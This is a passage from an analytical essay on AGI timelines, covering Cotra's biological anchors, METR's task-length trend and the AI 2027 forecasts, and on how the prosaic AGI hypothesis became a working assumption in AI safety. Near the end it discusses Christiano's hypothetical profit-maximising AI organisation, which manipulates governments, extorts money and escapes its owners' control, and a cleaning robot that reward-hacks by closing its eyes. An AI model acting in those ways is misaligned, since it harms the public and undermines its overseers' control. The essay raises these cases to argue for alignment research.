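
The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. For these, the compute depends on how long the model has to work before it finds out how well it did:

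training compute = FLOP per second of the model's experience × number of examples × seconds per example

Cotra thought a transformative model might use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and need around 2 × 10¹³ examples. Training would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, 7 × 10³² if each lasts an hour, and 6 × 10³⁶ if each lasts a year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a model can learn to run a year-long project by practising much shorter tasks.

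When Cotra combined the anchors, about half of her probability fell below 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly a trillion times what GPT-3 had used. She then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

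Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### From compute to a date

A simplified version needs only three numbers:

years to wait = log(compute required ÷ largest run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Growth here means growth in *effective compute*, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as more calculation. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

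Suppose AGI requires 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 10¹² times GPT-3's training compute, rounded down to 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 22 years, so AGI arrives around 2042. If the requirement is actually a thousand times higher, AGI arrives about five years later.

| Yearly growth | Arrival if AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP | Arrival if it needs 10³⁸ FLOP |
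|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | 2032 | 2035 |
| 3.6-fold | 2042 | 2047 |
| 1.7-fold | 2072 | 2085 |

Because growth is exponential, underestimating the target by a factor of 1,000 adds only three to five years at the faster growth rates. It adds 13 years at the slowest rate, so the forecast depends partly on whether spending on AI levels off before anyone reaches the target. Cotra's full model gave a median later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow.

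Cotra's biggest mistake was her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compares her assumptions with what happened. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

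Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that matching the performance of a 2012 network took 44 times less compute by 2019. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model because she thought progress would be harder there than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more to gain, than on easy ones like the task in that study. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of her forecasting model, and nostalgebraist had identified it as a weakness.

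In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

The simplified example can be checked against today's numbers in the same way. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Efficiency gains of threefold a year for five years multiply that by about 240, to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2020 standards. Developers had covered about six of the twelve orders of magnitude in those five years. If compute adjusted for efficiency kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the other six would take until about 2031.

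None of this shows that 10³⁵ is the right target. Alexander thinks the anchors match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but an impression of the remaining distance is weak evidence.

### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo thought the growth rates were a distraction from the main disagreement. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster in 2016. Researchers have the same ideas as in real life, but projects that used 10²³ FLOP can use 10³⁵. He asks how likely it is that somebody builds transformative AI by the end of 2020.

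This takes affordability out of the argument and leaves only the sufficiency premise. Kokotajlo describes five things people might build:

- **OmegaStar**, a brain-sized version of DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, trained on the 30,000 games in the Steam store and on predicting the whole internet.
- **Amp(GPT-7)**, a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that splits tasks into parts and calls copies of itself to do them.
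- **Crystal Nights**, a simulated world in which creatures evolve intelligence. It would have to be a million times more efficient than real evolution to fit the budget.
- **Skunkworks**, automated engineering that tests huge numbers of designs in detailed simulations.
- **Neuromorph**, a search through simulated brains with roughly realistic wiring until one of them learns.

Cotra's median implied a chance of about 50 percent. Kokotajlo put it at 99 percent, then lowered his estimate to 90 percent to allow for the possibility that people who disagreed with him knew something he didn't. He calculated that somebody who answered 80 percent should expect transformative AI around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra expected it.

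The thought experiment is useful because a sceptic has to explain why all five projects would fail, but it makes the question look easier than it is. The fairy supplies compute and memory but no data, and GPT-7 needs 10¹⁷ data points, over 300 times Epoch AI's estimate of all the usable public text. Kokotajlo would make up the difference with video and audio, from which the model may or may not learn the same things. Crystal Nights uses brute force to search for a missing idea. If it were the only project to succeed, AGI would have needed a new idea after all, and the extra compute would have made it possible to find that idea.

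### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the whole approach was wrong. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists mostly of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated that a brain does about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by around 2010. They did so in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

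According to Yudkowsky, the date AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at that level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky compares forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy. Combining several such comparisons doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. He also points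 out that forecasters tend to put AGI about 30 years away, as Cotra's report did.

The reply to Yudkowsky is that the anchors provide an upper bound on the date. Cotra argued in the report that by the time somebody can afford to build transformative AI by one expensive route, somebody will plausibly have built it by that route or a cheaper one. If people find better methods, as Yudkowsky expects, it would only arrive sooner. On this reading, the 2050s were a soft upper limit, although Cotra herself treated them as a central estimate because she thought other delays might cancel out the bias toward late dates.

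This answers the 20-watt comparison fairly well, because training a huge network might produce AGI, while supplying 20 watts to a chip doesn't give anyone a way to build it. However, the bound holds only if training a huge network works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, suspecting that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. The reply therefore assumes the sufficiency premise and can't be used to defend it.

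Events since then have favoured Cotra on the method and Yudkowsky on the date. Deep learning kept improving well past the point where he expected it to level off, though developers also added reinforcement learning, which he wasn't describing. But he had argued that Cotra allowed far too little for better algorithms, and her estimate of algorithmic progress was the one that proved wrong. He said her estimate implied that somebody could match a modern Go program with the techniques of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which he found absurd.

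### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050.

One reason was that she now set a lower threshold. An AI that could automate AI research might be enough to transform the world fairly soon afterwards, even if it couldn't yet do most other jobs. She also thought it more likely that developers could train such a model on short tasks. In the formula above, going from hour-long examples to one-second examples cuts the compute 3,600-fold, which is equivalent to about six years of the growth she had expected. Another reason was that AI had progressed faster than she expected. She listed possible regulation and the enormous investment needed for the largest training runs as reasons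 it could take longer.

Only the last of these reasons is empirical evidence that known methods are enough. The lower bar changed what she was forecasting, and the argument about short tasks is a judgement about how well models generalise, which critics such as Sutskever dispute.

### METR's task-length trend

Newer forecasts often extend a trend in what models can do, rather than relying on comparisons with the brain. The most influential trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, called the model's *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish them in five minutes.

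METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached time horizons of about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in between five and six doublings, or about 20 months, reaching a working year in mid-2028.

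The growth rate again matters more than the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move the mid-2028 date by only about four months.

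The meaning of a year-long horizon is much less clear. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can finish a year's worth of programming could therefore still be bad at deciding what to program.

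### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Four years after his thought experiment, Kokotajlo led a more detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a month-by-month story in which AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding, takes over its research, and becomes superintelligent, all in 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose dates close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that could replace the programmers was 2030.

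Lifland and Kokotajlo have since revised their dates in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

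AI Futures Project was unhappy that these forecasts relied so heavily on METR's trend. In August, it wrote that it wasn't clear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1, and that the gain doubled every five months. An automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Reaching that takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The group's other methods gave similar dates. That agreement gives the forecast some support, but the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

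The newest and sharpest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. The milestone is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

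The forecasters changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The evidence is striking, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Because the forecast moved this far in three months on one uncertain estimate, it could easily move back.

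### If progress needs a new method

All of these forecasts would suffer if known methods weren't enough, but in different ways.

If the hypothesis is false, Cotra's forecast would have no compute requirement to target, since no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods. The date would again depend on when somebody had the right idea. That might not be late, since, as Alexander pointed out, the data centres already exist.

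METR's trend would be harder to interpret. It has already continued through one change of method. Alexander notes that it became steeper around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, so extending the line allows for new inventions but assumes that improvements of that size will keep coming. If good judgement or learning on the job needs something more, horizons might keep doubling on checkable tasks while companies still couldn't hand over whole jobs. The November results look a little like this.

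In "AI 2027", known methods only have to automate AI research. The automated researchers then discover new methods, including a better form of memory. The forecast could therefore still hold if today's models lack something that only other jobs need. It would fail if they lack the judgement to choose good research directions, since the automated researchers would then be fast but unproductive. The evidence on their judgement is mixed. Models did badly on METR's tests, but the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research, on tasks with checkable answers.

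| Forecast | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report (2020) | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052 |
| Cotra's update (2022) | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2040 |
| Davidson's model (2023) | AGI | 50% by 2043 |
| Davidson's model with measured growth (2025) | AGI | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

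The last row is the least comparable with the others, because a superhuman AI researcher could exist some time before AI transforms the economy. Still, Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved earlier across several methods, with compute-based models now centred on the 2030s. Cotra's 2020 report put the probability of dates that early well below 50%.

Much of this change has little to do with whether known methods are enough. Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's model, which moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030 without any new evidence about what compute can achieve. Somebody who gave prosaic AGI a 30 percent chance in 2020 could accept all of those corrections and still give it 30 percent, though they should expect to find out sooner whether it is right.

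## How a minority conjecture became a working assumption

When Christiano described prosaic AGI in 2016, he had to argue that the idea deserved attention. Ten years later, most people who work on AI safety reason as if AGI will be developed from today's language models, though some may be acting on this assumption without believing it.

### Three attitudes to the same claim

Three researchers who study how to make language models safer could write much the same papers even if they treat the hypothesis differently. Ana might give it a 90 percent chance of being right. Ben might give it only 30 percent but plan as if it were true, because he thinks his work matters most in that case. Carla might never have asked herself what else AGI could be.

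One way to tell them apart is to ask a question that depends on what form AGI takes, such as whether limits on large data centres could stop a dangerous project. Suppose the limits would work 90 percent of the time if AGI is a giant language model, but only 20 percent of the time if it is a new algorithm that runs on a few chips. When pressed, Carla agrees that there is a 30 percent chance of the new algorithm. Her overall estimate should be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20, or 69 percent. If she still says 90, she has left out the alternative she just accepted. Ben might also say 90, but he would explain that he was only talking about the case he is planning for.

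### 2016–2018: taking the possibility seriously

MIRI was agnostic in 2016 about whether advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the day, despite its reputation for having expected AGI to need deep new theory. It said so in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (MIRI 2016), published six months before Christiano's post, and assigned half its team for at least a year to working out what to do if similar techniques did produce AGI. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk from the same year, calls it "plausible" that AGI will share many qualities with existing systems. MIRI's researchers later put most of the machine learning agenda aside because they didn't find its problems tractable enough.

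MIRI did think that *aligning* AGI required new theory. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that humanity could probably "hill-climb its way to AGI" without understanding what it was doing, much as evolution produced human brains with no theory of intelligence. This worried him because he expected such a system to be too opaque to align. MIRI was therefore looking for a new foundation for optimisation, designed to be transparent, that could replace gradient descent. It wasn't trying to beat machine learning on speed or efficiency, and Soares admitted that its algorithms wouldn't be able to classify images of cats any time soon.

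A clearer example of disbelief is *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, in which the mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin (2017) predicted that if strong AI arrived within about a hundred years, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, not just from scaling up and gradually modifying existing deep learning. Unlike Christiano, she gave examples of how big an idea had to be. She classed neural networks and backpropagation as major advances, and new network designs, such as convolutional networks, as minor ones. By that standard the transformer, which Google published four months later, would presumably be minor. If a scaled-up transformer became an AGI without any larger discovery, her prediction would be wrong.

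Some people at OpenAI were more optimistic. Amodei was already developing his Big Blob of Compute idea in 2017. In November 2018 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a conference that after reviewing six years of progress he thought people should treat near-term AGI as a serious possibility, though he did not say it was likely.

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that even he had put the odds at only about 50% in 2019, though this was much higher than anyone else's estimate. He was recalling this after his bet had proved very successful, so the exact number doesn't mean much.

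### Branwen's comparison of the laboratories

By 2020 the disagreement had begun to affect what companies built. Google had invented the transformer and had more money and computers than OpenAI, but it was OpenAI that trained GPT-3. Gwern argued that this was because OpenAI believed in the scaling hypothesis and its rivals didn't.

He thought OpenAI was making a start-up's bet on a truth that others had missed. It couldn't match DeepMind's staff or Google funding, so it used simple algorithms on large, simple networks and hoped that each success would attract enough money for a bigger attempt. He believed this was why OpenAI had changed its corporate structure, since a charity without a very rich patron would struggle to pay for the computers.

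DeepMind was still looking for the right algorithms and would spend heavily only once it had a design that worked, as it had with AlphaZero, its program for Go and other board games. Gwern guessed that this approach would take another decade or two. Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, seemed to him too practical to care much about AGI. It experimented with very large models, but mainly ones it might use in products such as Google Translate.

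As evidence, he challenged readers to name any conventional model from the about three months since GPT-3 that was even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3.

As an outsider, Gwern inferred what companies believed from what they published, but a company may hold back because of cost, secrecy or caution. His picture of DeepMind also went out of date quickly. DeepMind trained Gopher, which was 60 percent larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, but announced it only a year later. Still, his account fits the order of events, in which OpenAI made the expensive bet first and the others followed once they had seen the result.

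### How people reacted to GPT-3

Gwern hadn't always believed in scaling either. When he first became interested in AI in 2004, the idea struck him as numerology, and before GPT-3 he expected returns to start diminishing around 100 billion parameters. He wrote of the hypothesis's early supporters, "I was wrong and they were right."

In 2022, Gwern recalled that the first consensus was that GPT-3 was a disappointing paper, because a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 had gained only moderately on benchmarks. Six months later, by his account, people had played with the model and researchers were explaining that the result had been obvious all along. By 2022 they found it boring that bigger models did better. Gwern is a partisan and enjoys mocking his opponents, but if he is right, some researchers went from dismissing the idea to taking it for granted without ever arguing for it.

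Most of the field hadn't gone even that far. In the same essay he called scaling "still a minority paradigm" and said the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it.

A few people explained in public what had changed their minds. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, had guessed in 2015 that there was a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2045. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), he moved that date forward to 2035. His main surprise was how fast unsupervised learning had improved. In this method, a network learns from raw data such as text, without human labels. Deep reinforcement learning had done slightly better than he expected, and transfer from one task to another had done worse. Part of the ten-year shift came not from new evidence but from correcting his old forecast, which had squeezed 40 percent of the probability into five years, a choice he now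 thought absurd.

In a discussion of GPT-3, the psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what such systems could do, but he denied that this showed a path to general intelligence. He argued that people use language to express and understand intentions, while GPT-3 only continues text, and that this was why nobody was using it to answer their email. People now use its successors to answer email, so that example no longer holds, but his distinction between an impressive system and a general one is still reasonable.

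GPT-3 made some people in AI safety feel that they were running out of time. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes a July 2021 comment by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later joined Anthropic. He wrote that prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get" and that the deadline might be very early. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that language models would become AGI, since an early deadline leaves no time to prepare for anything else.

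According to the same essay, Yudkowsky told its author privately that a future GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence. This account is second-hand, but it is compatible with his published doubts that a scaled-up GPT would get very far by itself. Whether his remark supports the prosaic AGI hypothesis depends on what the other things are, since one of them might be a new idea.

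### ChatGPT and the reasoning models

In 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the other companies panicked. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the merged lab to focus on Gemini, its answer to ChatGPT. According to Gwern, this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single network that played games, captioned pictures and controlled a robot arm.

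ChatGPT was a somewhat better version of a model that OpenAI already sold, with a more convenient website. It showed that there was a huge market for language models but was weak evidence that they would become AGI. Google's change of direction is therefore better explained by competition than by a belief that they would. The change still had a large effect on research, because a laboratory racing to build a better chatbot has fewer people to work on other ideas.

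Some people changed their minds about AGI itself. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, said when he left Google in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had spent years studying how the brain learns, hoping to improve artificial networks. But GPT-4 seemed to store far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so he began to suspect that backpropagation was a better learning method than the brain's. Byrnes compares the same two systems and concludes that the brain's method is better, because people need much less data.

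Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had argued for decades that thought depends on loops, in which a mind perceives and reacts to itself. In 2023 he said that he had never expected a network in which signals travel only forwards to produce anything like thinking, and that it was traumatic to see his core beliefs collapse. A chatbot arguably contains a kind of loop, because it uses each word it produces as input for the next.

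The reasoning models persuaded a different kind of sceptic. When o3 did so well on his ARC puzzles in December 2024, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do. But he did not conclude that scaling had been enough. He pointed out that giving GPT-4 more compute would not have got the same result, and he guessed that o3 worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning. So he could become more optimistic about AI and still think he had been right about language models.

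In a remark that Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that deep learning took off only once somebody had the "conviction" that combining "the right stuff, which already exists" with enough data and compute would work. By November 2025, he no longer thought all the right stuff existed, though he still had faith in deep learning.

By February 2026, Amodei had become much more confident, giving his "country of geniuses" a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 percent to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check. Excluding the disasters, his estimate implies about a 95 percent chance (90 out of 95) that the methods will work in time.

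### Byrnes's 95 percent

In 2025 Byrnes estimated in *Foom & Doom 1* that "probably >95%" of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He based this on his impression of a field he knows well and disagrees with, not on a survey.

Byrnes also noticed that many of these people readily agree, when asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer any other question about the future as though they won't. This is Carla's mistake, and it means that Byrnes's 95 percent can't be a count of believers. Some of these people may be planning for the most urgent case, as Ben is, without saying so every time. But a planner should be able to explain why they are ignoring the alternative, and Byrnes seems to be describing people who stop thinking about it.

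### What surveys of researchers found

The best-known evidence on the other side is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, 67 percent worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research and about 20 percent were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 percent said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

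Respondents could skip topics. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 percent answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with bodies. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 people. That's enough to show a clear majority among those who answered, but those who chose to may not be typical.

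Journalists sometimes reported the result as a different claim. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the question to language models. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, treats doubt about AGI as doubt about the whole investment, although a model can be very profitable without being general.

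Katja Grace and colleagues have run larger surveys on when researchers expect AI to reach certain milestones. In 2016 they asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the first since ChatGPT's release.

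Changing the 2023 survey question from automating every task to automating every *occupation* moved the forecast date from 2047 to 2116. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The later date also conflicts with Patel's remark to Amodei that nobody still doubts AGI will arrive this century. These questions were about timing, not method, so a researcher could answer 2047 and still expect two new paradigms before then.

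Both surveys are also getting old. Grace's came before the reasoning models, and AAAI's before this year's mathematical proofs. Professional forecasters have since moved their predicted dates much earlier.

| Group | Date | What they said or did | Attitude it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | Stayed agnostic, but gave half its team to the case | Planning for it |
| Scaling advocates at OpenAI | 2018–2020 | Bet the company on larger models | Belief, with a lot of doubt |
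| DeepMind and Google Brain | 2020 | Spent more on other approaches, according to Gwern | Disbelief or little interest |
| People in AI safety | 2025 | Over 95 percent expect a continuous path, according to Byrnes | A mixture of all three |
| Respondents to the AAAI survey | 2025 | 76 percent thought scaling unlikely to yield AGI | Disbelief in scaling alone |
| Amodei | 2026 | Gave 90 percent within ten years | Belief |

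### Why the groups are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from the wording. Someone who accepts prosaic AGI but rejects the strong scaling hypothesis might well say that *scaling up* current approaches is unlikely to be enough. "Unlikely" is also vague. Christiano originally estimated only that the chance was above 10 percent, and many people would call a 20 percent chance unlikely.

The meaning of "current approach" is also unclear. The first reasoning model came out while AAAI's panel was working on its report, so one respondent might have counted the way it was trained, while another might have had GPT-4 in mind. A better survey would ask for the probability that AGI will be a descendant of today's language models, another deep learning system, or something else.

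But different wording can't explain all of the disagreement. AAAI also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, such as explicit logic, AI would need for human-level reasoning. Almost 62 percent of those who answered said at least half. It's unclear how to measure that share, and 79 percent of the people who answered the reasoning questions said reasoning was relevant to their own research. Still, people who think the system would need to be at least half symbolic disagree with Amodei.

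People also choose their fields, and somebody who expects AGI in 2100, after several discoveries, has less reason to work on AI safety now. In AAAI's survey, 24 percent of respondents did not call scaling unlikely to work. If that share is typical of AI researchers, people with this view would have to be 60 times as likely as their colleagues to join AI safety to make up 95 percent of the field. Self-selection probably isn't that strong, so some people must pick up the assumption from their colleagues after they arrive. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, is an exception. He sat on AAAI's panel and said that the vast investments in scaling had "always seemed to me to be misplaced".

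Both sides also have financial motives. Amodei's company needs investors to believe that larger models will keep getting better, and people who don't believe it are less likely to apply for a job there. LeCun and Sutton have founded companies that need investors to believe the opposite. Professors have careers to protect. Gwern recalls that general-purpose language models made whole research topics obsolete, such as programs designed specifically to rewrite text in another style. Researchers whose speciality might be next have a motive to doubt scaling, though years of work on a hard problem may also have taught them something about it that the enthusiasts don't know.

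## The case for aligning AI built from known methods

Someone who gives prosaic AGI only a 20 percent chance may still have good reasons to work on aligning it. Christiano claimed in 2016 that nobody had an alignment method ready to use and that building prosaic AGI wouldn't provide one. He also claimed that useful work could start immediately and that this work would matter most if AGI came soon.

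### An organisation that maximises profit

Christiano illustrates what could go wrong with a decentralised autonomous organisation, a business run by software with no human managers. Its owners use RL to train it to maximise profit. A very powerful one might make cheaper goods than any human company, but it might also manipulate governments or extort money, since those can be profitable. The owners benefit as long as they control its computers and reward signal, and the law protects everyone else as long as the organisation is too weak to evade the law. Both kinds of control could fail as AI improves.

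An organisation can easily calculate its profit, but not what its shareholders would want if they understood everything it was doing. Christiano thought that people could already write candidate code for superhuman reinforcement learning, but that nobody could write code that might make such a system pursue human values, or even say which experiments would help.

Everyone could agree to use only weaker systems that people can control. But a company that broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few cheats might soon overtake everyone else. Christiano thought people would probably cope, though with "a significant risk of trouble".

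One commenter objected that RL doesn't necessarily produce an AI that wants reward. Rewards change the network, so well-chosen ones might produce an AI that cares about what people want. This objection makes the profit-obsessed organisation less inevitable. Christiano agreed that an AI can earn a lot of reward without trying to get it, but replied that nobody knew how to choose rewards that would make it care about what people want.

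### Would building AGI show how to align it?

Developers of prosaic AGI would gain no new insight into intelligence by building it, but they could run experiments on it. Christiano thought this might make alignment research several times more efficient, but wouldn't suddenly show researchers how to proceed if they had no idea before. And if alignment turned out to be easy, researchers could solve it quickly and move on, so starting early would take little of their time.

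Christiano also thought that a lack of knowledge about AGI wasn't holding back existing alignment ideas, but his later projects suggest otherwise. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used images in its experiments because AI was still so bad at conversation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) noted that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. Companies then built such models to make AI more capable, which gave alignment researchers systems that could already interpret words like "honest" and "harmful" roughly as people do.

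Capabilities research therefore provided more than Christiano expected, though researchers still had to find ways to use it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he is still very worried about future ones.

### The cost of not knowing the design

Christiano thought alignment work could start in 2016 because the main proposals depended little on details such as the network's architecture. He also considered the worst case, in which every possible design of AGI needs a completely different alignment method. Even then, he argued, there is a limit to how much faster researchers could work if they knew the design in advance:

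largest speed-up = 1 / *p*

Suppose *p*, the probability of the most likely design, is 0.25. A researcher who now spends 100 hours on that design has a 25 percent chance of working on the right one, so the expected useful work is 25 hours. If the researcher waits until the design is known, all 100 hours are useful. Waiting therefore makes each hour at most four times as valuable, and less if some of the work applies to several designs.

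Another commenter thought *p* should be the probability of the *least* likely design. Suppose there are five designs, with probabilities of 25, 25, 25, 20 and 5 percent, and the field divides its effort in the same proportions. If the 5 percent design is the right one, only a twentieth of the work was useful, and knowing in advance would have made the field 20 times faster. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the expected value of the first extra hour of work, which should go to the most likely design. He accepted that an unlucky researcher could do far worse.

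Both calculations are correct, but Christiano's is about the average outcome and the commenter's is about the worst one. Dividing the effort would reduce the average share of useful work only slightly, from 25 percent to 23 percent.

A bigger weakness is that the limit covers only the value of knowing the design, not the value of having the AI to experiment on, which Christiano himself thought might make research several times more efficient. If that tripled the value of an hour, on top of the factor of four, waiting would make each hour 12 times as useful. Waiting could still be a mistake, because very few hours might be left.

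### Extra weight for early AGI

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. He based this on diminishing returns. If AGI comes late, many other people will probably have worked on the problem, so one early hour makes less difference. He also thought early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic, which makes sense because there would be less time for anyone to have a new idea.

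Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within 15 years, a 50 percent chance that it will be prosaic if it comes that soon, and a 10 percent chance that it will be prosaic if it comes later. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 18 percent. If the early cases count ten times as much as the later ones, prosaic AGI accounts for 39 percent of the total importance. If they count twice as much, the share is 23 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on this multiplier, which Christiano got from "simple heuristics".

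The same weighting also favours preparing for other kinds of early AGI. In this example, early AGI that needs a new idea accounts for another 36 percent. Christiano's guess is therefore a better argument for preparing for early AGI than for concentrating on prosaic AGI. The stronger reason to concentrate on prosaic AGI is that researchers can already study the methods it would use.

### The cleaning robot and the backflip

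Christiano had helped to write a research agenda along these lines five months before his post. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine-learning system could cause an accident, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
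- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn which stray objects to throw away, although nobody has time to check every decision.
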